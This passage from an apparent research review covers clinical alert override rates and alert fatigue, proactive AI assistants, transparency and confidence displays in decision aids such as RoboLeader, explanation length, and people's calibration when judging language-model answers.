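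Rates also differ by setting and kind of alert. The table adds figures from *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) and from two studies of a single kind of alert, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* and *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*.

| Kind of alert | Setting | Year | Alerts | Overridden | Source |
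|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | US teaching hospital and 36 primary care practices | Three years, published by 2018 | 158,023 | 81% | Légat and colleagues |
| All drug alerts | Seoul hospital | 2016–2017 | 2,706,395 | 62% | Cha and colleagues |
| Drug interactions | Wards of one large hospital | Published 2023 | 7,098 | 92% | *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* |
| Blood pressure in kidney disease | Primary care | Published 2025 | 1,243 | 60% | *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* |

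The Seoul figure is probably too low because it comes from computer logs, which count an alert as followed if the doctor removes the order. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined the medical records behind 382 alerts in the same hospital's emergency department. Doctors had often removed an order after an alert and then entered it again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides reclassified at least 155 of the 182 alerts that the log showed as followed.

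### When is an override a mistake?

An override is a mistake only if the alert was worth following. In Park and colleagues' sample, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the prescribing doctor had responded appropriately.

| | Relevant alerts | Irrelevant alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the alert | 13 | 8 |
| Doctor overrode the alert | 15 | 340 |
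| Reviewers could not judge the response | 0 | 6 |

Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant, and doctors responded appropriately to 353, or 92%. Ignoring every alert would have been right about as often, in 354 cases. Still, doctors could partly tell the alerts apart, since they followed 46% of the relevant ones and about 2% of the irrelevant ones. It is worrying that they overrode 15 relevant alerts, which is easy to miss when looking only at the overall 92%.

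The sample came from the 20 drug alerts that doctors overrode most often, so the share of relevant alerts across the hospital may be higher. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on the relevance of the alerts and 0.28 on the doctors' responses.

Légat and colleagues describe two common sources of irrelevant allergy alerts. Some rules warn about a whole class of drugs when the patient reacted to only one. Many allergy lists are also wrong, often because someone recorded an ordinary side effect as an allergy. In one study, 55 patients whose skin tests had shown no penicillin allergy later returned to the medical centre, where staff recorded 20 of them as allergic again without good reason.

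Some overrides only postpone a decision. In the blood-pressure study, doctors who overrode the alert had to select a reason. In 650 of 742 cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient first. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital technology, therefore warns against treating overrides as a direct sign of fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

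### Overload or desensitisation?

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts because they receive so many. One explanation is that doctors with many alerts and complicated patients are overloaded, and lack the time and attention to pick out the alerts that matter. Another is desensitisation, in which doctors gradually stop responding to an alert they keep seeing. A hospital could reduce overload by showing fewer alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

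*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the network's 93 family doctors and 19 nurse practitioners received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%, too low to fall much further, so most of the evidence comes from the reminders.

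To test for overload, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians by how many patients and visits they had, how ill the patients were, how many alerts they received per visit and how many of those were repeats. A repeat was an alert the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. They could not judge the relevance of more than a million alerts, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. About 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug alerts were repeats.

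After adjustment for the other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate (5% to 14%). The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference.

These are relative reductions. If a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, one who gets four would accept 14% and one who gets five would accept about 10%. The average number accepted per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 to 0.49. If the extra reminders caused the decline, sending more would reduce the total number that clinicians accept.

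Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders that ran for at least six months. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have started high and then dropped. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 showed that pattern, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, especially among clinicians who already received thousands of alerts a year and may have tired of them before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In Seoul, the override rate began to rise faster after 12 months, and the increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. But the number of alerts rose at about the same time,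 so overload could also explain this.

The evidence for overload is also limited because it comes from comparing clinicians, not from changing how many alerts they received. A clinician who ignores a reminder may see it again at the next visit, so low acceptance could cause repeated reminders as well as result from them. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeated reminders if they had overridden the first one, but only 52% if they had accepted it, so many may have been sticking to an earlier decision about that patient.

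Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit a simple overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they were taking, may explain this. They also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

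### Why more alerts usually means worse alerts

When hospitals add alerts, the average quality of the alerts usually falls. The most important warnings tend to be added first, and later ones cover milder or less likely risks, so a smaller share of alerts is worth acting on, as with ship alarms.

Suppose a hospital shows 100 alerts a week, of which 30 are relevant. It then adds 100 alerts about minor risks, of which five are relevant. The share of relevant alerts drops from 30% to 17.5%. A doctor who followed every relevant alert and overrode all the others would override 70% of alerts before the change and 82.5% after it. An increase in overrides like the one at the two US centres could therefore occur without fatigue. To show fatigue, researchers need evidence that people respond less to alerts of the same quality when they receive more of them.

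The same problem affects studies of removing alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Pharmacists' override rate then fell from 93% to 86%, so the share of alerts they followed doubled from 7% to 14%. But this could have happened even if the pharmacists behaved as before. If they follow seven alerts out of 100, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will still follow seven, but out of 50, or 14%. A better test would compare their responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

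*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a larger cut in alerts at a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign reduced the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance, but the same doubt applies to this improvement. Removing useless alerts is worthwhile even if it only saves time, provided the useful ones remain.

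Hospitals can also keep the alerts but vary how forcefully they appear. In a tiered system, a severe risk interrupts the doctor and a minor one appears as a note. The Seoul system marks severity by colour and shows every alert as a line of text beneath the order, with no window to close. Its logged override rate was lower than the rates many hospitals report, but the hospitals and their alerts differ. Park and colleagues' findings also suggest that the log missed many overrides.

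Learned suppression uses a patient's record to predict which alerts are irrelevant and hides them. For example, a system might hide a penicillin warning if the patient has since taken a similar drug safely. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes a prototype, HELIOT, that identified relevant allergy alerts better than conventional rules did, but its test used synthetic patients. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports that single-site studies dominate the research on AI-based decision support. Suppression is also risky because a doctor may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the order is safe.

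### Less advice of the same quality

In an experiment, researchers can vary the amount of advice while keeping all of it correct, which they cannot do with hospital records. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

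The AI advised one group on all eight decisions and the other on all but two, which were picked at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice on the same terms.

The effect depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. The 115 who rated their own expertise highest switched to the AI's recommendation in 53% of decisions if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the others, the figures were 68% and 73%, which did not differ significantly. The effect itself differed significantly between those who rated themselves highest and the others (*p* = 0.016). People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the silences.

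The AI's silences seem to have prevented a decline in the self-rated experts' use of advice. When these participants had first chosen a bad option, both groups switched about equally often (61% and 57%) before the AI's first silence, or the equivalent point in the other group. Afterwards, the rate was 67% with the selective AI and 41% with the one that always advised. Confidence in the AI's recommendations did not change in the same way, so reliance again changed without a matching change in trust.

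Self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding with the selective AI, scoring it 2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that people tire from repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion, and that they could rest when it gave none. But they estimate that lower mental demand raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

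The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of quantity. On the two decisions where the selective AI gave no advice, the other AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, even if their own choice was equally good. Those participants so received more needless disagreement as well as more advice. The researchers found no sign that the number of disagreements explained the result, but an experiment without the needless ones would be a cleaner test. Participants with the selective AI had also read that it would offer advice when its input was likely to help. Real users might not believe this for long if the AI seemed to choose at random when to advise them.

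Because all the advice was correct, the experiment cannot show whether the silences would also make people more willing to follow wrong advice.

### Help that arrives unasked

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared programming assistants that wait for requests with ones that offer help unasked. Eighteen programmers each completed three small tasks with different versions of an assistant. One version mostly waited for requests. Another also sent messages and edited code unasked, and a third did the same but showed what it was working on with its own cursor and separate conversation threads.

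| | On request | Unasked | Unasked, with visible activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Time to interpret each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |

Programmers accepted 53% of the AI's unrequested offers of help, ignored or missed 35%, and dismissed or undid the other 12% because they were disruptive. They spent less time interpreting each response when the AI took the initiative, but did not finish the tasks significantly faster. They may have spent less time because the help fitted their work better, as Pu and colleagues suggest, or because they examined it less carefully. Half of the programmers came to rely on the AI to write the code while they watched and reviewed, and one noticed that they were paying less attention to what it wrote. Six worried about relying on it too much and losing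 control.

How often an assistant makes suggestions also matters. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write code with an ordinary chat assistant and with one of three versions that also made suggestions. Students passed 12% to 18% more of the tests of their code with these versions than with the ordinary assistant. One version waited at least 20 seconds between sets of three suggestions, and 90% of its users preferred it to the ordinary assistant. Another waited only five seconds between sets of five, and 47% of its users preferred it. They opened more suggestions per task than users of the slower version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 against 3.1), although these differences were not statistically significant.

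Frequency may not be the only reason the students disliked the faster version. Chen and colleagues had also removed some of its guiding prompts, which may have made its suggestions less useful. The experiment also does not show that unrequested help is better than requested help, because the ordinary assistant, unlike the others, could not see the students' code.

Timing can matter as much as frequency. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional developers who used an assistant in their normal work for five days. The developers opened 52% of its offers to review code they had just committed (saved as a finished piece of work). When it offered more help after they had rejected one of its edits, they opened only 31% of the offers and dismissed 62%. Pu and colleagues similarly found that programmers welcomed help after running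 a program but often not during a pause, when they were likely to be thinking. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) therefore separates what prompts a system to check whether help is relevant from the conditions under which it should offer help.

Kuo and colleagues found no decline in the developers' interest over the five days, but the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to eight, so people who disliked the offers may have dropped out. Opening an offer did not mean that a developer trusted it. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

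Advice that appears automatically can also reach people before they have formed a view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit they did not know an answer, even when the advice was wrong. In one experiment, participants chose whether to see the advice; in another, with 853 people, they saw it automatically. In both, offering money for correct answers improved accuracy when people had advice, which suggests that they used it more carefully when something was at stake. Because requested and automatic advice were tested in separate experiments, the results cannot show whether having to ask makes people more careful.

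## Does showing operators more of the system's reasoning help them judge its advice?

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much an automated aid shows of what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. A ship's officer who sees only a recommendation to turn 30 degrees to starboard has to accept or reject it as it stands. If the display also lists the ships and rules the aid considered, the officer may notice that one is missing. Transparency should help operators tell right advice from wrong, but it also gives them more to read and may make a bad recommendation look well founded.

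### Three levels of transparency

Many of the experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed for the US Army. It draws on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. In Endsley's theory, people perceive the parts of a situation, understand what they mean together, and predict what will happen next. The transparency model has a matching level for each. On a ship's bridge, the levels might look like this:

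| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aid's current state, goal and proposed action | Turn 30 degrees to starboard to avoid the tanker |
| 2 | The reasons for the action and the constraints on it | The tanker is crossing from starboard, so this ship must give way; there is a sandbank to port |
| 3 | The predicted result, its likelihood and any uncertainty | Pass 0.8 miles behind the tanker in nine minutes, if the tanker keeps its speed |

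A system can also show its reasoning graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a map, designed by Kilgore and Voshell, for choosing among several uncrewed vehicles. Larger icons mark the vehicles that would reach the target sooner, and fainter icons mark those less suited to the task. An operator can see at a glance that the aid passed over the nearest vehicle because that vehicle lacked the right equipment.

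Chen and colleagues expect transparency, if it works, to raise trust when the aid is good and lower it when the aid is poor. Some later research departed from this idea. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015), a robot simulation experiment, found that people who received more information trusted the robot more, and concluded that the display was effective for calibrating trust. But higher trust is better calibrated only if trust was too low before.

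### Reasons that expose a mistake

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. An aid recommended a plan for each mission, but the recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions, so someone who always accepted it would have been right only 62.5% of the time. The first of three displays showed basic information about the plan, the second added the aid's reasoning, and the third also added predicted outcomes and uncertainty.

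Operators used the advice more accurately when the display showed more of the system's reasoning, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence department (Bhaskara, 2017). Their trust rose only when the display included information about uncertainty. Marking the doubtful cases may make the others easier to trust.

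Bhaskara compared this experiment with four other early studies, and the results for trust were mixed. In one by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust rose when the display included reasoning but not when it also included uncertainty. Operators in Mercado and colleagues' experiment found a display with uncertainty more usable, while those in Stowers and colleagues' experiment found it less usable. Showing reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies adding still more information reduced performance.

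The best-documented case of this reversal comes from the US Army's RoboLeader experiments, described in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). In the first experiment, 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated town while watching camera feeds for threats. An aid called RoboLeader recommended a route change 18 times, and 12 of the recommendations were right. A commander also told participants by message whether the dangers marked on their map were real or had cleared, so they could work out the right route without the aid.

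Twenty participants saw only the recommendation. Another 20 also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The other 20 saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour.

| | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
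| Right decisions (out of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People who saw the reason followed wrong advice 19% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the recommendation. They followed right advice almost as often (91% against 93%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more sceptical. The reason probably showed them what to check. If RoboLeader gave a possible bomb as the reason for a detour, they could look for a message from the commander that the area was clear.

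Adding the age of the information undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues think that the extra detail was ambiguous, and that participants responded by deferring to the aid. A one-hour-old report of a bomb is hard to interpret without knowing how long such reports stay valid. They also suggest that participants had too much information. Ambiguity is the more likely explanation, because the addition was only a few characters long, and participants who saw it reported less time pressure than those who saw the reason alone and did not take significantly longer to decide. However, the experiment did not measure whether participants found the information ambiguous.

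The group that was best at judging the advice trusted the aid least, and significantly less than the group that also saw the age of the information. Their lower trust was reasonable because the aid was wrong a third of the time. A designer who compared the displays only by trust ratings would have chosen the one that showed the information's age.

### More right advice accepted, wrong advice still missed

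In RoboLeader, participants had to remember or find the relevant message before they could check a reason. Researchers at the University of Western Australia built a task that put everything needed for the check on one screen. For each mission, participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of detection. Each factor had a stated importance, and hazards on the map, such as storms, changed the figures. An aid recommended one of the vehicles but sometimes left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect. For example, it might add only ten minutes to a journey for a storm that would add 14.

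Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave each of 193 participants one of two displays. One showed the aid's final figures for each vehicle. The other also showed which hazards the aid had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each, so participants could check its calculations against the map. The aid made no errors in either 65% or 90% of missions.

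Participants who saw only the final figures made less use of correct recommendations from the 65% aid than from the 90% aid. The detailed display removed this difference and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. The improvement is hard to interpret because a response counted as correct only if participants accepted the correct recommendation and identified whether the information behind it was accurate. They may have become better at spotting harmless errors as well as less inclined to reject good advice.

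The detailed display did not help people catch the better aid's wrong recommendations. They rejected 65% of these with the detailed display and 67% with only the final figures. When the detailed display accompanied the aid that was right 65% of the time, they rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the display less closely when the aid was usually right. The experiment did not record where they looked, so they may have looked and failed to notice the error, as many of the Berlin students did with the simulated life-support system. Trust depended on the aid's accuracy and not on the display.

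A later experiment on the same task gave a similar result. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students complete 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display showed only how the aid had ranked the importance of travel time, fuel and detection. For the other half, it also showed the aid's calculations. The overall figures for right decisions below are derived from the acceptance and rejection rates.

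| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Right decisions overall | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The detailed display made students more accurate and slightly faster, and they reported a lower workload. But nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more correct advice. Before using the aid, the students had completed 20 practice missions alone and chosen correctly in 83% of them, taking about 14 seconds each. With the basic display, the aid saved them time but did not make them more accurate than they had been alone. It may even have made them slightly less accurate, since the practice missions came first and students probably improved with experience.

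Right advice may be easier to confirm than wrong advice is to reject, which would explain why the display helped only when the advice was right. When all the aid's figures match the map, the operator can accept the recommendation quickly. To reject a wrong one, the operator has to notice a missing symbol or an incorrect number on a screen where green outlines and labels such as "better" favour the aid's choice. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

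Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency also made people agree with the aid more in two of their earlier experiments. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. In the used-car experiment, people also agreed with the AI more when they saw more detailed advice.

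### Do confidence figures tell operators when to check?

An aid can also show how likely each recommendation is to be right. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, 67 of the students saw a label beside each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that the aid was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The researchers explained these percentages in advance, and each label appeared in half of the missions.

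The students used the labels. They accepted 91% of right recommendations when the aid was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident, but they also rejected fewer of the wrong ones when it was highly confident (64%, compared with 74%). These effects cancelled out, so students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who did not. The detailed display did not change this, although the researchers had expected students to study it more closely when confidence was low.

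The labels had only modest value to begin with. A student who is right 83% of the time alone, and who ignores the aid when it is somewhat confident and follows it when it is highly confident, would average 86.5%, the same as students achieved with the detailed display and no labels. A label also cannot show which of the somewhat confident recommendations are wrong. Since 60% of them are right, rejecting them because of the label alone would lose more right answers than it gained. The label is useful only if it leads the student to look for an error or to rely on a judgement better than the aid's.

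Confidence figures are more useful when low confidence means that the aid is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their results with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. The aid in that study was right in 89% of high-confidence cases but only 25% of low-confidence ones. Pilots who saw its confidence in each case followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall accuracy. Some simply rejected all low-confidence advice, which usually worked, although a quarter of that advice was right.

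Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested confidence figures in a task closer to the officer's. Fifty-six students steered a ship on a screen to avoid one other ship, with an aid that recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Half also saw a confidence percentage. They followed 75% of the recommended turns and the others followed 72%, which was not a significant difference. Seeing the confidence percentage had no significant effect on safety or trust either. The researchers had expected better results, partly because a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens had found that transparency generally improves accuracy and makes people depend more on automation.

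The confidence figures may have been part of the problem, because they made the aid's performance look much more even than it was. The screen showed 65% to 69% confidence in the hardest encounters, where the aid was right about 58% of the time, and only 75% to 80% in the easiest, where it was always right. Students may not have needed the figures anyway, since they received a score after every encounter and could see the ships' positions. Across both groups, students followed the aid in 81% of easy encounters and 64% of hard ones.

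### Explaining the aid's rules in advance

Pharmer and colleagues also tried giving the explanation before the task. In an earlier study with the same simulator, students had often rejected advice to turn left in front of the other ship, because they had learned that the collision regulations favour turning right to pass behind it. The researchers changed the aid to take this rule into account, along with safety and efficiency, and then told 72 students which factors it considered. A student who saw a recommendation to turn left would know that the aid had weighed the rule against safety and efficiency.

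These students followed 72% of correct recommendations to turn, compared with 66% in the earlier study. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the increase to the explanation, but the evidence is weak. They had no comparison group that used the new aid without the explanation, so the increase could have come from the aid itself. They also report two figures, 48% and 63%, for how often students in the earlier study followed advice to turn left. The rate in the new study was 61%, which is higher than only the first figure.

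The paper is also inconsistent about whether ships passed at a safer distance than in the earlier study. The discussion of this experiment reports an improvement, but the general discussion reports none. There is also little sign that the explanation helped students recognise bad advice, since they followed 68% of the wrong recommendations, nearly the same rate as for the right ones. An operator can know which factors an aid considers without knowing whether it has measured them correctly in a particular encounter.

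### Something to check, and time to check it

If reasons help mainly by directing operators to other evidence, they should matter less when that evidence is already easy to see. In the second RoboLeader experiment, Wright and colleagues made it easier to see by giving 60 new participants a map that showed the dangers on both the proposed route and the current one. Those who saw only the recommendation accepted an average of 1.00 wrong recommendations out of six, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. Adding reasons lowered this only to 0.90, and adding the age of the information raised it to 1.50. None of the differences between the displays was significant.

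The fuller map seems to have had most of the effect that the reasons had in the first experiment. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so this comparison is less reliable than those within each one. Wright (2016) also notes in her dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, that people with the fuller map rejected more recommendations in general. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect greater scepticism instead of better judgement.

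This may also explain why some additions worked and others did not. Participants could check a possible bomb against the commander's messages, but they had nothing to check the age of a report against. Uncertainty information can differ in the same way. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in Mercado and colleagues' experiment concerned environmental conditions, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed. An officer who sees such a warning can look out of the window or at the radar, while an officer given only a confidence figure of 60% has no particular place to look.

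Giving operators something to check is not enough if they do not check it carefully, as happened with the 90% aid in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment. Lack of time was probably not the reason, because participants had 60 seconds for each mission and rarely needed even 20. The RoboLeader simulation paused while participants decided, but an officer approaching another ship cannot pause the encounter and may have other ships to watch.

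Tatasciore and colleagues advise care with transparency when decisions are urgent, as in ship navigation. They also note that studies of experts in realistic tasks, including a 2024 study of ship navigation by Van de Merwe and colleagues, have generally found that transparency improves performance. The students they tested decided faster with the detailed display, perhaps because its symbols and bar graphs showed calculations they would otherwise have had to do themselves. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that displays made mostly of text are more likely to slow people down.

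Chen and colleagues propose that in an emergency an operator may need only the recommended action and its predicted outcome, not the reasons. The officer would see the turn to starboard and the distance at which the ship should pass the tanker. This would be quick to read, but it would leave out the kind of information that helped RoboLeader's users catch its mistakes. If the aid had failed to detect a fishing boat, the predicted distance from the tanker would still look safe. The radar screen could also mark the vessels that the aid had taken into account. The marks would take little time to read, and the officer would be able to see that the fishing boat was unmarked. None of these experiments tested such a display.

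## Can an explanation be too long or too detailed?

The displays in those simulator experiments added a few words, numbers or symbols to each recommendation. Other systems add much more, and an AI model may write several paragraphs to justify a one-word answer. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) ran an early test of whether an explanation can be too detailed, with people taking an online course.

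The students graded one another's essays. A program then adjusted the grades, because some students mark more harshly or less accurately than others. Kizilcec randomly varied what 103 students saw with their final grade. One group read only that their peers had given them this grade. A second group also read a short account of the procedure, including the program's correction for graders' bias and accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus the raw grades from each peer and how the program had adjusted them.

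The students had also graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected. Kizilcec treated a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the student's own. The trust score, from 0 to 6, averaged four ratings: how well students understood the grading, how fair and how accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers.

| Information shown | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after a grade close to expectations |
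|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and raw scores | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students trusted the system more when they read about the procedure, but not when they also saw the raw scores. Across all students, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust (*p* = 0.42), but its effect depended on whether the grade was disappointing (*p* = 0.035). Kizilcec argues that people who get bad news look for a reason, and that a fair procedure can help them accept it. The raw scores may have drawn their attention back to the bad news or confused them. Students who saw the scores rated their own understanding lower than those who saw only the procedure.

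The evidence for this pattern is limited. The short account closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied students partly because satisfied students trusted the system less (3.70 against 4.18). Kizilcec tested that gap within each group but did not report a direct comparison of disappointed students across groups. Each group had only 30 to 39 students. The raw scores were also a different kind of information from the procedure, so the experiment can't show whether a longer account of the procedure would have lowered trust too.

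### Is there a best amount of detail?

Kizilcec described the results as initial evidence of a bell-shaped relationship, in which trust rises with the amount of information up to a point and then falls. Others call this an inverted U. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) presents the relationship as a finding of large-scale studies, but the 2021 paper it credits, by Buçinca and colleagues, is mainly about how to make people think before they accept an AI's advice.

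Later experiments disagree about whether more detail lowers trust. In *Explanations that backfire*, 573 people judged AI systems that decided which patients to treat first or predicted whether offenders would reoffend. They saw no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. Simple explanations had stronger effects on trust and understanding than detailed ones, which fits the idea that too much detail overloads people. But opaque explanations lowered both, and if trust followed an inverted U, a little information should have helped.

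In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), 32 participants read short or detailed descriptions of the data used to train AI systems. The detailed versions raised ratings of trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them even though they took more mental effort. The experiment tested only two levels of detail, so ratings might still fall if descriptions became even longer.

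Anik and Bunt also tested progressive disclosure, in which a system reveals further detail only when the reader asks for it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence, and it recommends progressive disclosure for people who are tired or short of time. In Anik and Bunt's experiment, revealing detail in steps did not reliably reduce mental effort or change trust, although participants felt they learned more. With 32 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction in effort. The detailed descriptions also took only moderate effort, an average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so there was little overload to relieve.

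Higher ratings may not mean better understanding. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt note that participants overlooked parts of the detailed descriptions, and warn that people may overestimate how well they understand a system. Participants made no decisions with real consequences, so the experiment can't show whether overestimating their understanding would lead them to follow bad advice.

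The content of an explanation can matter more than its length. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) asked 509 online workers to forecast demand for ten products, then showed them an algorithm's forecasts and let them revise their own. Everyone saw the same forecasts, but one group learned nothing about the algorithm, another learned that it averaged the last ten periods, and a third learned that it was a neural network and saw its calculations.

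| | No explanation | Simple average | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Shift towards the algorithm's forecast | 49% | 36% | 56% |
| Average error of final forecasts (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

Explaining the simple method, a plain average, made people use the advice less, while explaining the complex one, a neural network, made them use it more. Information overload does not explain this, because the explanation that reduced use was the one people understood best. Haubitz and colleagues think that people expect algorithms to be sophisticated and are disappointed by a plain average. The more a participant thought the method was too simple for the task, the less they used its forecasts. Thinking it too complex made no significant difference.

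These participants were wrong to discount the average, because demand varied randomly around a steady level and no other method could be expected to do better. The algorithm's forecasts had an average error of 66 units, so all three groups would have done better by copying them. Haubitz and colleagues had seen the same reaction in a class of 450 students choosing which spare parts to stock. About 95% wanted to know how an algorithm reached its advice, but those who received an explanation of a simple algorithm followed its advice less.

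### Do longer answers make people too confident?

The explanations in those experiments mostly described how a system works in general. A language model usually justifies each answer separately, and people may judge the answer partly by how the justification reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in such answers with the model's own.

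A model's confidence here is a probability that users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, it is the probability the model assigns to the option it chooses. For short answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". People saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

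Steyvers and colleagues then compared people with the model in two ways. The first was calibration error, or how far confidence departs from accuracy. They sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|.

If people are 90% sure of a group of answers but only 60% of those answers are right, that group contributes a difference of 30 percentage points. The calibration gap is people's calibration error minus the model's.

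The second comparison used a discrimination score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is how far people's score falls below the model's. In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers, with explanations in the models' usual style.

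| Model and task | Model's discrimination | People's discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

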